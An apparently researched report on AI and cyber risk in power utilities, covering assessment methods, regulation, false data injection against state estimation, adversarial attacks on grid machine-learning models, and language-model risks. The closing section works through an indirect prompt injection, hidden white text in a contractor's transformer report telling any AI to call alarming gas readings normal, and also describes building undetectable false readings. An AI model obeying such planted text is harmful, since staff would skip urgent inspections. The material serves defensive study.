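One remedy is to make a second, simple forecast from the utility's own thermometers and, on very cold days, schedule for the higher of the two forecasts. Starting an extra plant costs money, but the protection works even if the engineers don't know what went wrong. It therefore covers attacks, drift, unannounced updates and planners who have stopped paying attention, and no other method here covers all four.

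CCE has weaknesses too. It takes scarce experts a lot of time, so a company can use it for only a few events. A model that drifts slowly and wastes a little money every day will never be one of them. The engineers can also miss an event or misjudge its consequences. GAO found that the Energy Department's own assessment of cyber risk to the grid used a model that covered only part of the network and showed it as it was around 1980. In March 2026 the department still had no date for a plan that would include a full assessment.

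The laboratory has started to apply this thinking to AI. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the Energy Department, assesses the consequences of using AI in transmission and distribution.

### Testbeds and exercises

A testbed is a copy of part of a power system on which engineers can try attacks safely. It may be entirely simulated, or it may combine a simulated grid with real relays and controllers. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, researchers used a real 27-ton diesel generator and opened and closed its circuit breaker out of step with the grid, which shook the machine until it broke. The test showed that commands alone can destroy heavy equipment, which a checklist could not have demonstrated.

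A utility can test a forecasting model by running it alongside the old method for a year without acting on its forecasts. Staff can also feed it false temperatures and see how far the forecast moves before anyone notices. These tests catch faults that the testers have thought of, under conditions that occur during the trial. If a dangerous cold spell comes once in five years on average, a one-year trial has about a one-in-five chance of including one. After the supplier updates the model, the results describe a version that the utility no longer uses.

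Exercises test how people respond to an attack. NERC runs an exercise called GridEx every two years, most recently in November 2025. Utilities and government agencies across North America respond to a scripted series of cyber and physical attacks, while senior executives and officials discuss a similar crisis. The organizers then publish lessons on topics such as communications and mutual aid. An exercise could include a misleading forecast to test whether planners question it. However, participants know that something is about to go wrong, so they are likely to be more suspicious than during normal work.

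### Methods made for AI

In April 2024, the Energy Department made an early attempt to fill the gap with a report on AI's benefits and risks for critical energy infrastructure. It sorted the risks into unintended failures, attacks on AI, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI supply chain. These are close to the Department of Homeland Security's three categories, but list the supply chain separately. The report is now mostly of historical interest, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025 and because the report described the risks without giving utilities a procedure for assessing them.

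NIST is developing something closer to a procedure. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). A profile adapts NIST's voluntary framework to a particular purpose. This one adds considerations about AI to the framework's existing goals under three headings, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. "Secure" means protecting AI systems, which would include the forecast. "Detect" means using AI for defence, and "Thwart" means resisting attackers who use AI.

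The profile isn't finished. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that some US agencies now use for ordinary AI products. NIST reported that participants at a January 2026 workshop raised governance problems and asked how stable the document would be over time. In April, NIST also released a concept note for a separate profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, according to AlgeriaTech.

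The most specific guidance for utilities is the December 2025 document from CISA and its partners. It sets out four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, how developers build it securely, and what staff need to learn.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job, or whether an established tool would do.
3. Set up governance and testing, with clear responsibilities.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes, so that people can notice a failure and operate without the AI.

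The agencies list the main risks along with their effects on physical operations. These risks include drift, poor explainability and poor training data, which limits how good a model can be. Poor explainability means that people can't tell why a model produced a result, so errors take longer to diagnose. For example, if the forecast for Tuesday is 300 MW lower than planners expect, they can't easily tell whether it reflects a real change or an error.

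Operator load is the burden that false alarms place on staff. The agencies advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. For example, suppose a model checks 1,000 transformers, five of which are about to fail. If it catches 90% of the failing ones and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones, it will produce four or five correct warnings and about 20 false ones. The model sounds accurate, but about 80% of its alarms are false, and staff may learn to ignore it.

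The opposite problem is dependency, where people who rely on a model may miss what it misses and lose the skill to work without it. This is the only method discussed here that explicitly lists the complacent planner as a risk. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI against other sensors and having clear procedures for invalid output. They also want utilities to set thresholds at which a system returns to non-AI methods. For example, the utility might go back to its old forecasting method whenever the forecast's average error over a week exceeded 4%.

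The agencies also advise utilities to send data out of the OT network to the AI, so that the AI doesn't need permanent access to the network. They recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs, and requiring suppliers to explain what AI is in their products and let operators switch it off. Their bluntest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

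The guidance is voluntary and has other limits, some of which the agencies admit. Current international standards for AI are mostly designed for IT, and it is unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for OT. The agencies' worked example also covers fewer risks than their list. In it, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with a goal of cutting downtime by 25%. The only risk in the company's summary is replacing parts too early. The summary mentions neither an attack on the model nor a missed failure, which would usually be worse than early replacement.

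### The law in the United States

No federal standard deals specifically with AI in grid operations. A post on Energy Central points out that almost all the CIP standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. The existing rules still apply, however, when someone connects AI to a protected system. According to Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, NERC has told the Energy Department that it will identify and monitor the risks. The International Society of Automation (2025), an engineers' association, has proposed "bright-line criteria" to guide regulators. Its briefing treats generative AI separately from classical machine learning.

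FERC's recent cybersecurity decisions are about networks in general. In June 2025 it approved a standard that requires utilities to monitor traffic inside their protected networks as well as at the edges, according to a summary by MRO (2026), one of NERC's regional partners. In March 2026 it approved 11 modified standards to allow for virtualization, in which one physical machine runs several separate virtual computers (FERC, *Order No. 919; Virtualization Reliability Standards*, 2026).

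On the same day, FERC tightened the rules for low-impact systems. GAO had warned in 2019 that an attacker could attack many small sites at once, each below the threshold for the full set of rules. Utilities will now have to verify remote users' identities at such sites, protect those users' login details in transit, and detect malicious communications. The change affects a large share of the grid. In its January roadmap, NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology used for generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside medium- and high-impact coverage.

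FERC's auditors reported this October that chatbots and assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot were increasingly embedded in networks subject to CIP. Utilities generally controlled the tools' access to protected systems and information, though their methods varied, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. The auditors applied the existing rules on who may have access. Those rules are based on the assumption that an approved tool changes little before its next review, which Keirsten Brager argues is seldom true of AI in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*. Brager wants utilities to review a tool again when it gains new data, new permissions or a new model.

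A separate set of proposed rules concerns AI as a user of electricity, rather than its use in control rooms. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent FERC a proposal in November for reliability standards covering data centres and similar customers. The October draft applied to computing sites of 50 MW or more, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*.

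A US utility could therefore start using the machine learning forecast without seeking approval from NERC or FERC. Other reliability standards would still require grid operators to carry reserves and keep supply and demand in balance, whatever software made the forecast. State regulators may ask for more, as New York's have done with their inventory.

### The law in the European Union

Three EU laws could apply to a single forecast. One is the NIS2 directive, which covers most medium-sized and large energy companies. These companies must manage cyber risk, including risk from suppliers, and their directors must oversee that work. After a serious incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification. The largest companies can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover,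 whichever is higher.

The network code on cybersecurity, in force since June 2024, covers only electricity. It applies to companies whose failure could disturb cross-border flows, with the strictest rules for those that could disturb them most. Companies, countries and regions all have to assess risks in a repeating cycle. This makes the code closer than CIP to the consequence-driven method, and an assessor could well ask what happens if several companies rely on one forecast. Neither law sets a test for the accuracy of a machine learning model.

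The AI Act does have such requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Their providers will have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and protect against tampering with training data or inputs. These duties match the four faults in the example more closely than anything in American law.

They may not apply to the forecast, though. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk. The act's recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself, such as those that monitor water pressure. A forecast that helps planners choose power plants probably doesn't qualify. A model that decided when to disconnect customers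 to prevent a collapse would be much more likely to qualify.

Amendments that took effect in July also delayed the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028.

### Does compliance measure security or paperwork?

A common complaint about compliance is that it rewards good records. An auditor can see that a utility has a policy and a signed form for every change without knowing whether an intruder could get in. FERC's latest audits include a case that supports this complaint. Several companies had their power plants monitored and controlled from one shared control centre. Each company rated its own systems as low impact, but together the plants met the criteria for medium impact. None of the companies' procedures considered the plants' combined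 impact, which is what would matter to an attacker who got into the control centre.

FERC's staff found this problem through auditing, which involves more than reading documents. In FERC-led audits, they interview people at several levels, visit sites and watch equipment operate, according to *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned* by Industrial Defender, a company that sells compliance software. GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs* takes the main message to be that utilities need evidence of what staff do, not just a policy. The auditors also recommend practices that go beyond the rules. In 2025, they advised utilities to count distributed energy resources when rating their control centres, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025).

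The reply is convincing about how FERC audits, but FERC's staff lead audits of only a few companies each year. In 2025 and 2026 they found that the companies met most of the requirements, but also found some possible violations and remaining risks. Without published data that compares audit results with later break-ins, outsiders can't tell how much safer a utility with a good result is. The strongest evidence that compliance helps comes from attacks like the one in Poland, where the intruders succeeded because of weaknesses that an inspector with a checklist could have found.

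Even a thorough site visit won't reveal that a forecast has drifted if the server running it was never on the list of systems the rules cover. But if the rules are extended to cover that server, a utility that fears a fine may keep an old tool that auditors understand, even when a newer one would protect the grid better. In a white paper on testing new technology, NERC acknowledges that utilities have to weigh security and reliability against the risk of penalties for breaking the rules.

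## How can false data mislead the grid's software, and what does machine learning change?

An attacker who changes several meter readings in a consistent way can give a control centre a wrong picture of the grid without setting off the usual check for faulty data. Researchers proved this in 2009, before machine learning was common in control rooms. Machine-learning models have since given defenders another way to detect false readings, but attackers can fool or corrupt the models. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations and laboratories, and there appears to be no public record of such an attack on a working grid.

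### How a control centre works out the state of its grid

A control centre receives thousands of readings, some late, missing or slightly wrong. A calculation called state estimation infers the grid's condition from these readings. Operators use the result to see which lines are close to their limits and what would happen if one failed.

The unknowns are the voltages at the grid's buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Each voltage has a size and a phase angle, which describes how far its wave runs ahead of or behind the wave at a reference bus. Engineers often use a simplified version called the DC model, which keeps only the angles. In this model, the power flowing along a line equals the difference between the angles at its two ends, divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. The readings then depend on the angles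 as follows:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown angles, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers, set by the grid's layout and reactances, that gives the effect of each angle on each reading. There are more readings than unknowns, so no set of angles usually matches all of them exactly. The software chooses the angles that come closest:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

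This least-squares estimate makes the sum of the squared mismatches as small as possible, with W giving more weight to accurate meters.

The mismatches that remain, z − Hx̂, are called residuals. To look for bad data, the software divides each residual by its meter's typical error, squares the results and adds them up. The total, J, averages about m − n when the meters have only ordinary random errors, so a much larger J suggests that a meter is broken or falsified. Operators choose a threshold that J would exceed only, say, 5% of the time from ordinary errors alone. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (2026) describes this chi-squared test, named after the distribution that J follows, as the most widely deployed detector.

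### An example with three meters

Suppose three buses form a triangle, every line has a reactance of 1, and one unit of power is 100 MW. The angles are 0 at bus 1, −0.1 at bus 2 and −0.2 at bus 3, so the flows are P12 = 0.1, P13 = 0.2 and P23 = 0.1. Because each flow is the difference between two angles, P12 + P23 − P13 must equal zero whatever the angles are.

| Readings | P12 | P13 | P23 | P12 + P23 − P13 | Result of the test |
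|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | Passes |
| One meter falsified | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | Fails |
| Two meters falsified together | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | Passes |

When only P13 is false, the least-squares calculation spreads the discrepancy of 0.1 equally, leaving a residual of 0.033 at each meter. If the typical meter error is 0.002, J is about 833, far above this grid's 5% threshold of 3.84. The test detects the error but can't show which meter is wrong, because all three residuals are the same size. Larger grids have more spare readings, which usually let the software find and discard a single faulty one.

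When P13 and P23 are both false, the readings fit perfectly, but the software calculates an angle of −0.3 for bus 3 instead of −0.2. Customers there appear to be using 50 MW when they are really using 30 MW.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on a grid of any size in the DC model. Suppose that an attacker wants to shift the estimated angles by some list of errors c. The attacker adds a = Hc to the true readings, and the estimate becomes x̂ + c. The new residuals are:

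(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

These are the same residuals as before the attack, so J hasn't changed and a stricter threshold doesn't help. The test checks whether the readings agree with one another and with the model of the grid, and false readings can do both.

Liu and colleagues simulated standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. The largest had 1,122 meters, and in most cases an attacker needed to falsify only 10 of them to add a chosen error to the estimate of one chosen angle. The number is small because each bus connects directly to only a few others, so a change in its angle affects only nearby readings.

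The full AC model also includes voltage magnitudes and is nonlinear, so a function h replaces H. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) gives the equivalent attack as a = h(xₐ) − h(x₀), where x₀ is the true state and xₐ is the false one. The right changes to the measurements now depend on the grid's state at that moment, so the attacker has to know more.

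A wrong estimate could hide an overloaded line or lead operators to move generation away from a line with plenty of spare capacity, though it doesn't cut anyone's power by itself. In an accident on 14 August 2003, outdated information about a line kept the Midwest grid coordinator's estimator from working properly for much of the afternoon. This contributed to a blackout in an area with about 50 million people.

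### What the attacker has to know and control

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) discussed the practical obstacles in a longer version of their paper. The attacker must know the grid's current configuration, which normally only the control centre knows. It changes often as equipment fails or crews take it out for maintenance. The attacker must also alter the readings, either at the meters, which are often inside guarded substations, or on the way to the estimator. Experienced operators might still notice something odd. The DC model also becomes inaccurate on large grids, which limits what an attack designed with it can achieve.

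The three-bus example understates the attacker's work. A real estimator usually also has readings of the power entering or leaving each bus. The two false flows imply that bus 2 supplies 10 MW, when it supplies nothing. If bus 2 has no generator, engineers can enter that as a known fact, and the attack then fails the test. If it has one, the attacker must also falsify the reading of its output and the readings at buses 1 and 3, which makes five false readings instead of two.

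### How operators can defeat it

One defence is to protect the meters, for instance with cryptography that reveals whether anyone has changed a reading in transit. In the example, protecting P13 stops the attacker from shifting bus 3's angle. The attacker can still shift bus 2's angle, because readings of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.05 are also consistent with each other. Protecting P12 as well rules out any consistent set of false readings.

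In the DC model, complete protection generally requires as many secure, independent readings as there are unknowns. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) simulates a 118-bus system with 591 readings and 235 unknowns. By the same reasoning, a utility would need to protect at least 235 of those readings, or about 40%. Protecting fewer makes an attack harder but not impossible.

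Another check uses phasor measurement units, sensors that measure phase angles directly and time-stamp each reading using satellite signals. A sensor at bus 3 would report −0.2 while the estimator calculated −0.3. This check works only if the attacker can't also falsify the sensor's readings. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) note in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, written for a task force of the engineers' association IEEE, that researchers have corrupted such readings in laboratory experiments by faking the satellite time signal.

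Operators can also change the grid itself so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date, which engineers call a moving target defence. Suppose a device on the line from bus 1 to bus 3 reduces its reactance from 1 to 0.8. The readings must now satisfy P12 + P23 − 0.8 × P13 = 0. An attacker who still adds 0.1 to both P13 and P23 breaks this rule by 0.02. With a typical meter error of 0.002, J averages nearly 40, and the test catches the attack. With errors of 0.01, the test would catch it only about a quarter of the time. A small change to the grid therefore helps only if the meters are accurate enough to detect the mismatch. The defence also has a running cost, because changing reactances moves power away from its cheapest routes.

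### Why researchers added learned detectors

Readings can obey the laws of physics and still be unusual. If bus 3 supplies a small town that never uses more than 35 MW at three in the morning, a reading of 50 MW at that hour should raise suspicion, even if it passes the residual test. Researchers therefore train models on examples of normal and falsified readings.

These detectors recognise attacks like those in their training data very well. Liu, Wu and Liu trained three of them on attacks of the 2009 kind, and all three scored at least 0.96 on a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But their scores fell sharply on six attacks generated by neural networks. One detector scored zero against all six, another scored zero against four, and the best scored between 0.52 and 0.69.

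To make such an attack, the attacker trains a neural network on past readings until it can produce a realistic set of new ones. The attacker doesn't need to know H, but does need other access. Liu, Wu and Liu assume an attacker who has a historical archive of readings and can replace the readings on their way from the substations to the control centre. Early versions were unreliable. In one study they cite, only about 55% of the generated attacks passed the residual test without further refinement.

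### Catching data that fit too well

Liu, Wu and Liu found that the newer attacks leave a trace because their false readings fit the model of the grid too well. Real meters make random errors, so true readings never fit perfectly. In the example, they might be 0.101, 0.198 and 0.102. A neural network can't predict these random errors. When it is trained to minimize squared error, the best it can do is produce the average reading for each situation, and averages contain little randomness.

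The standard test can't detect this because it looks only for values of J that are too large. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) explains that engineers left the low values unchecked because bad data normally make residuals bigger. Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower limit. They tried three types of learned attack on simulated grids, with demand patterns from Texas:

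| Test grid | Typical J, normal | Typical J, attacked | Caught by the standard test | Caught with a lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 40 | 2 to 10 | 1–5% | 89–93% |
| 118 buses | 355 | 8 to 16 | 2–5% | 99% |

The new test needs no examples of attacks and almost no computing time. About 4% of normal readings set off a false alarm, roughly the same share as with the standard test. If the estimator runs every five minutes, that means 11 or 12 false alarms a day, so an operator would probably want to make the test less sensitive, which would miss more attacks.

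The detection rate depends on how meter errors behave. When errors were correlated or didn't follow a bell curve, the test caught 70–88% of one type of attack on the 14-bus grid. Liu, Wu and Liu didn't test attackers who know about the lower limit. Such an attacker could try adding artificial errors to the generated readings, a possibility they leave for future work.

The lower limit also does not detect the 2009 attack, which adds its changes to genuine readings. Those readings keep their random errors, so J remains normal. To catch both attacks, a utility would have to combine the lower limit with another defence, such as protected meters or a detector trained on the older attacks.

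### Four ways to attack a learned model

Attackers can target every machine learning model that a utility adds, including the models that detect attacks. The literature on such attacks is fairly new. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid*, Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues (2024) compared their survey with five others from 2020 to 2023 and found that none of the others covered attacks on machine learning.

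| Attack | What the attacker does | Example in a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes a trained model's input slightly so that its output is wrong | Small errors in many weather readings distort a demand forecast |
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data so that the model learns the wrong behaviour | False meter readings teach a theft detector to ignore theft |
| Extraction | Builds a working copy of the model | A copy of an intrusion detector lets the attacker rehearse |
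| Training-data leakage | Infers facts about the data behind the model | A demand model reveals when a household is away |

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

### Evasion

An attacker can mislead any forecaster, human or machine, by making the weather look three degrees milder than it is. Evasion is subtler because the attacker uses errors small enough to pass as ordinary and arranges them so that their effects add up.

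Suppose a demand model uses 40 temperature readings, each of which moves the forecast by 5 MW per degree. Higher readings from 30 of the thermometers lower the forecast, and higher readings from the other 10 raise it. If every thermometer reads half a degree too high, the effects partly cancel and the forecast falls by 50 MW. If an attacker raises the 30 readings and lowers the other 10 by half a degree each, the forecast falls by 100 MW. In a model with thousands of inputs, the attacker can combine many more small changes. To detect false readings, the utility can make a second, independent forecast and look for neighbouring thermometers that suddenly disagree.

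Evading a false data detector is harder than fooling a forecast because the attacker must also pass the residual test. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe an experiment with a standard attack technique from image recognition. Slightly larger changes quickly raised the success rate against an image classifier, while the picture looked almost the same. When the target was a grid detector, the success rate stayed low, and the residuals crossed the alarm threshold before the attack became effective.

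Researchers have since found that they can take false data that already pass the residual test and adjust them until they fool the learned detector too. However, the more reliably the adjusted data avoid detection, the less of the attacker's intended error tends to remain.

Many evasion studies assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector or can test inputs on it repeatedly. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HKD-ACPA*, made neither assumption. Their attacker cuts or alters power lines, blocks some measurements and falsifies others to mislead the detector, a model that locates the damaged lines. The attacker has only local measurements, knowledge of the local grid and a record of the detector's past outputs, and uses them to train an imitation of the detector. In eight of ten settings on simulated grids with 30 and 118 buses, this attack worked better than attacks that could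 query the real detector.

Keeping a detector secret is therefore weak protection if its past outputs leak. But this attacker still needs a lot, including physical access to power lines, control over communication channels and intercepted records. The targeted area can also cover up to half the grid.

For *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sánchez Collado (2026) used a laboratory that connects real industrial controllers to simulated wind, solar and battery plants. One experiment tested two models designed to detect intruders in messages sent over Modbus, a common industrial protocol. Both initially detected 95% of attempts to flood the equipment with traffic. After only two features of the messages were changed, one model detected none of the attempts and the other detected 1%.

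For attacks that altered the plant's data, one model's detection rate fell from 89% to zero, but the other's rose from 89% to 100% because the changes made the attacks easier to spot. Running two different detectors can therefore help.

The experiment also favored the attacker, who had complete knowledge of the models. The changes were fairly large, up to 59% of one feature's normal range. Sánchez Collado made them directly to the numbers that the models read, rather than sending altered messages over the network. In a real attack, an altered message has to remain valid under the protocol and still do damage when it arrives.

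Utilities can make detectors harder to evade by training them on attacks designed to evade them or by filtering their inputs. Zografopoulos and colleagues say these defences work mainly against known methods, because the model then stays the same and a patient attacker can adapt to it. They recommend changing the grid's settings and rotating among several different models, since an attack designed for one model often fails against another.

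### Poisoning

Poisoning happens earlier, while the utility is collecting data to train a model. Electricity theft is a natural example, since the thief controls one source of the data. A theft detector learns each customer's normal consumption. If a tampered meter under-reports a little more every month, and the utility regularly retrains the model on recent readings, the model gradually learns to treat the low figures as normal. Sánchez Collado's survey of the field includes a 2020 study in which poisoning made a theft detector much less accurate. The utility can defend against this by keeping older data and comparing the total from a street's meters with the power that flows into the street.

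In one of Sánchez Collado's own experiments, the attacker added copies of real, harmless messages to the traffic used to train an intrusion detector, increasing that traffic by at most 5%. The detector's accuracy dropped from 99% to 92% with a 1% increase, and to 68% with 4% or more. For comparison, labelling everything an attack would have been about 62% accurate on the full dataset. This is stronger evidence than the Modbus experiment because the added messages were valid and equipment would accept them. But the attacker had to be inside the network, between a controller and the system supervising it, and had to know which features the model used.

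### Copying models and recovering their data

An attacker with a copy of a model can practise on it without alerting anyone, and can sometimes build that copy from the model's inputs and outputs. If a forecast is a weighted sum of 40 temperatures plus a constant, 41 suitable pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to calculate the 40 weights and the constant exactly. Copying a neural network takes far more pairs, but an approximate copy may be good enough for planning an attack.

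Few utilities let outsiders query their models, so researchers have looked for other ways to get information about them. Ren and colleagues used intercepted outputs. In Sánchez Collado's poisoning experiment, the attacker inferred the detector's results from whether the operators reacted, for example by resetting the network.

Sánchez Collado also studied an intruder who already has a model's files and needs to smuggle them out. Some intrusion detectors convert network traffic into images, which security teams may share with outside analysts. The intruder could hide the model in tiny changes to those images without affecting how well the detector worked. Since the intruder must first steal the files, ordinary access control is the obvious defence.

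There is less evidence about leaks of training data. Models are often more accurate on their training data than on other data. If a model's forecasts are usually wrong by 6% for buildings outside the training set but by only 2% for a particular building, that building's records were probably in the set. A model trained on a few homes could reveal when people are out, though a model of a whole city's demand reveals little about any one household. This risk is mostly inferred from other fields. Sánchez Collado reviewed 34 papers on attacks against grid models and counted only four as attacks on confidentiality, all of which copied models rather than recovering training data. Utilities can limit the risk by training on district totals when they don't need household data.

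### Explanations help attackers too

Operators want a model's results explained so that they can diagnose its errors more easily, and the EU's AI Act will require transparency for high-risk systems. A common kind of explanation ranks a model's inputs by their influence on the result. Sánchez Collado's main argument is that an attacker can also use this ranking to choose which inputs to change.

In the Modbus experiment, the ranking correctly identified the most damaging pair of features to alter. Results were mixed in an experiment on a model that classifies disturbances in power quality, such as voltage dips. The model normally had an accuracy of 98%. Sánchez Collado added noise to a quarter of its 640 inputs in the training data, choosing them at random or with one of three explanation methods:

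| How the attacker chose the inputs | Accuracy after poisoning |
|---|---|
| At random | 69% |
| SHAP | 80% |
| LRP | 48% |
| LIME | 39% |

Two of the methods made the attack more damaging, but SHAP, one of the best-known explanation methods, did worse than random choice.

Sánchez Collado also tried a stealthier version, which changed only the 43 inputs that both SHAP and LRP ranked highly. Accuracy stayed at 97%, but the number of disturbances the model labelled as normal rose from 26 to 276 on average. A utility that checked only overall accuracy would probably miss the increase. However, the result varied so much between runs (±372) that it is weak evidence of a reliable attack.

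The dissertation also includes a defence, a device between the controllers and the network that gives equipment a new address for each connection so that the model can't rely too much on addresses. With the device in place, one of the two main intrusion detectors stayed 100% accurate, and the other's accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%. But when Sánchez Collado attacked them with specially designed inputs, the first detector's accuracy fell to zero and the second's to 13%. Two detectors trained without labelled attacks also became much worse at their normal job, with one dropping from 87% to 47%. The dissertation's summary says that the defence "significantly improves the robustness" of detectors, which overstates these results.

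Some attacks can be detected without machine learning, using simple rules that have no training data to poison. In the Modbus experiment, the two models missed almost every case in which an intruder secretly relayed messages between two devices, even when the intruder made no attempt to evade them. Sánchez Collado points out that a simple rule can catch the usual form of this attack by raising an alarm when two devices claim the same network address.

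Utilities can still show explanations to operators and auditors while protecting the explanations as carefully as network diagrams or passwords.

### How realistic is this research?

None of the experiments described here took place on a working grid. Most used standard test grids with 14 to 300 buses, while large operators' estimators cover many thousands. Researchers use the test grids because they are public and make results comparable, whereas real grid data are confidential. Zografopoulos and colleagues warn that detectors tested only in idealised simulations often fail when used with real protection equipment, measurement noise and delays. Attacks designed in simulations may fail for the same reasons.

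Many studies also assume a well-informed attacker. Of the 34 papers that Sánchez Collado reviewed, 10 considered only attackers with full knowledge of the model, and another 10 included both these and less informed attackers. This assumption is reasonable for testing a defence, because a defence that stops a well-informed attacker is likely to stop weaker ones too, but it is less useful for estimating how likely an attack is.

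The results are also hard to check. Only 6 of the 34 papers came with source code, and only one set of code, from earlier work by Sánchez Collado, ran as supplied.

Attackers have falsified readings in other settings. Customers tamper with electricity meters to lower their bills. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while replaying recordings of normal readings to hide the attack. But neither example involved misleading a grid's state estimator with consistent false data, and nor did the incidents that Zografopoulos and colleagues cite as evidence of the threat, including the Ukrainian blackouts. Their report links the Polish attack of December 2025 to an outage affecting about half a million people, but no customer lost electricity in that attack.

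One likely reason for the lack of cases is that attackers have easier options. Someone with enough access to falsify dozens of readings consistently may also be able to open circuit breakers directly, as the attackers in Ukraine did. False data are more attractive to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, for example to profit from electricity prices, which researchers have shown is possible in theory. A successful attack like this might never become public. Utilities that keep their raw readings and compare them with independent sensors would have the best chance of discovering one afterwards.

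## What risks do language models and AI agents bring inside a utility?

Language models can't reliably distinguish information from instructions, so anyone who writes a document that a utility's assistant reads may be able to influence the assistant's answers to staff. Most of the assistants that utilities have described publicly can't operate equipment, so the more immediate danger is that a person acts on a false summary. The potential harm is greater when a utility lets an agent change records, send messages or issue commands.

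### What utilities use them for

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, chose to pilot a language model tool called Genie on maintenance requests. Owners of power plants and lines must tell CAISO before taking equipment out of service, and staff check every request because market and reliability studies rely on the information. Under the plan described in Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Genie will look for anomalies in new requests, identify which parts of the grid they affect and recommend next steps. Operators will still make the final decision.

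Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists outage modelling as another growing use. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that Duke Energy runs power flow simulations with AI. Not all of these tools are language models, and companies often don't say which are. Santee Cooper plans to use generative AI for first drafts and agents for multi-step processes, but declined to tell reporters which ones.

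| Use | What the AI produces | How a mistake could reach equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance records | Summaries, suggested priorities | A crew services the wrong machine, or arrives too late |
| Outage reports | Likely place and cause of a fault | A crew searches the wrong street while customers wait |
| Planning studies | Simulation set-ups, draft reports | The utility builds a line that is too small |
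| Operator advice | Suggested actions after an alarm | An operator switches the wrong line |
| Agents with control permissions | Commands | Directly, unless other software blocks the command |

Everything in this table except an agent's own commands takes effect only if a person acts on it. Planners have months to notice a mistake, while an operator facing an alarm may have a minute or two. The US Energy Department is funding AI tools that help operators in real time through its Genesis Mission, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

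### How text becomes a command

Well-written ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. A billing program treats whatever a customer types in the name field as a name, even if it looks like a command. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it needs as one stretch of text. It has learned to follow instructions, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will follow only the right ones.

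Prompt injection exploits this weakness. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker types instructions into the system, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants them in a web page, email, stored record or other material that the model reads later. Planted text can make a chatbot give a wrong answer. With an agent, it can also change which tool the agent uses, what values it enters and how it interprets the results, which could lead the agent to cancel an inspection, for example.

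### A contractor's report, step by step

Suppose a contractor tests the oil in a large transformer every year. This year's sample contains acetylene, a gas that forms when electricity arcs inside the tank, so engineers should inspect the transformer within days. An attacker who has taken over the contractor's email account adds a line to the report, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system to describe the results as normal.

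The utility's maintenance assistant extracts all the text from the file, including the line that staff can't see. Software that removes invisible text would stop this version of the attack, but it wouldn't stop an instruction in ordinary small print on page 30. Taking the gas readings directly from the laboratory's database is safer because the contractor's wording can't affect them there.

The assistant then writes that the oil is normal and the next test is due in a year. If it has read-only access, it can't overwrite the laboratory's figures, email other departments or close the maintenance case, so the damage is limited to one false summary.

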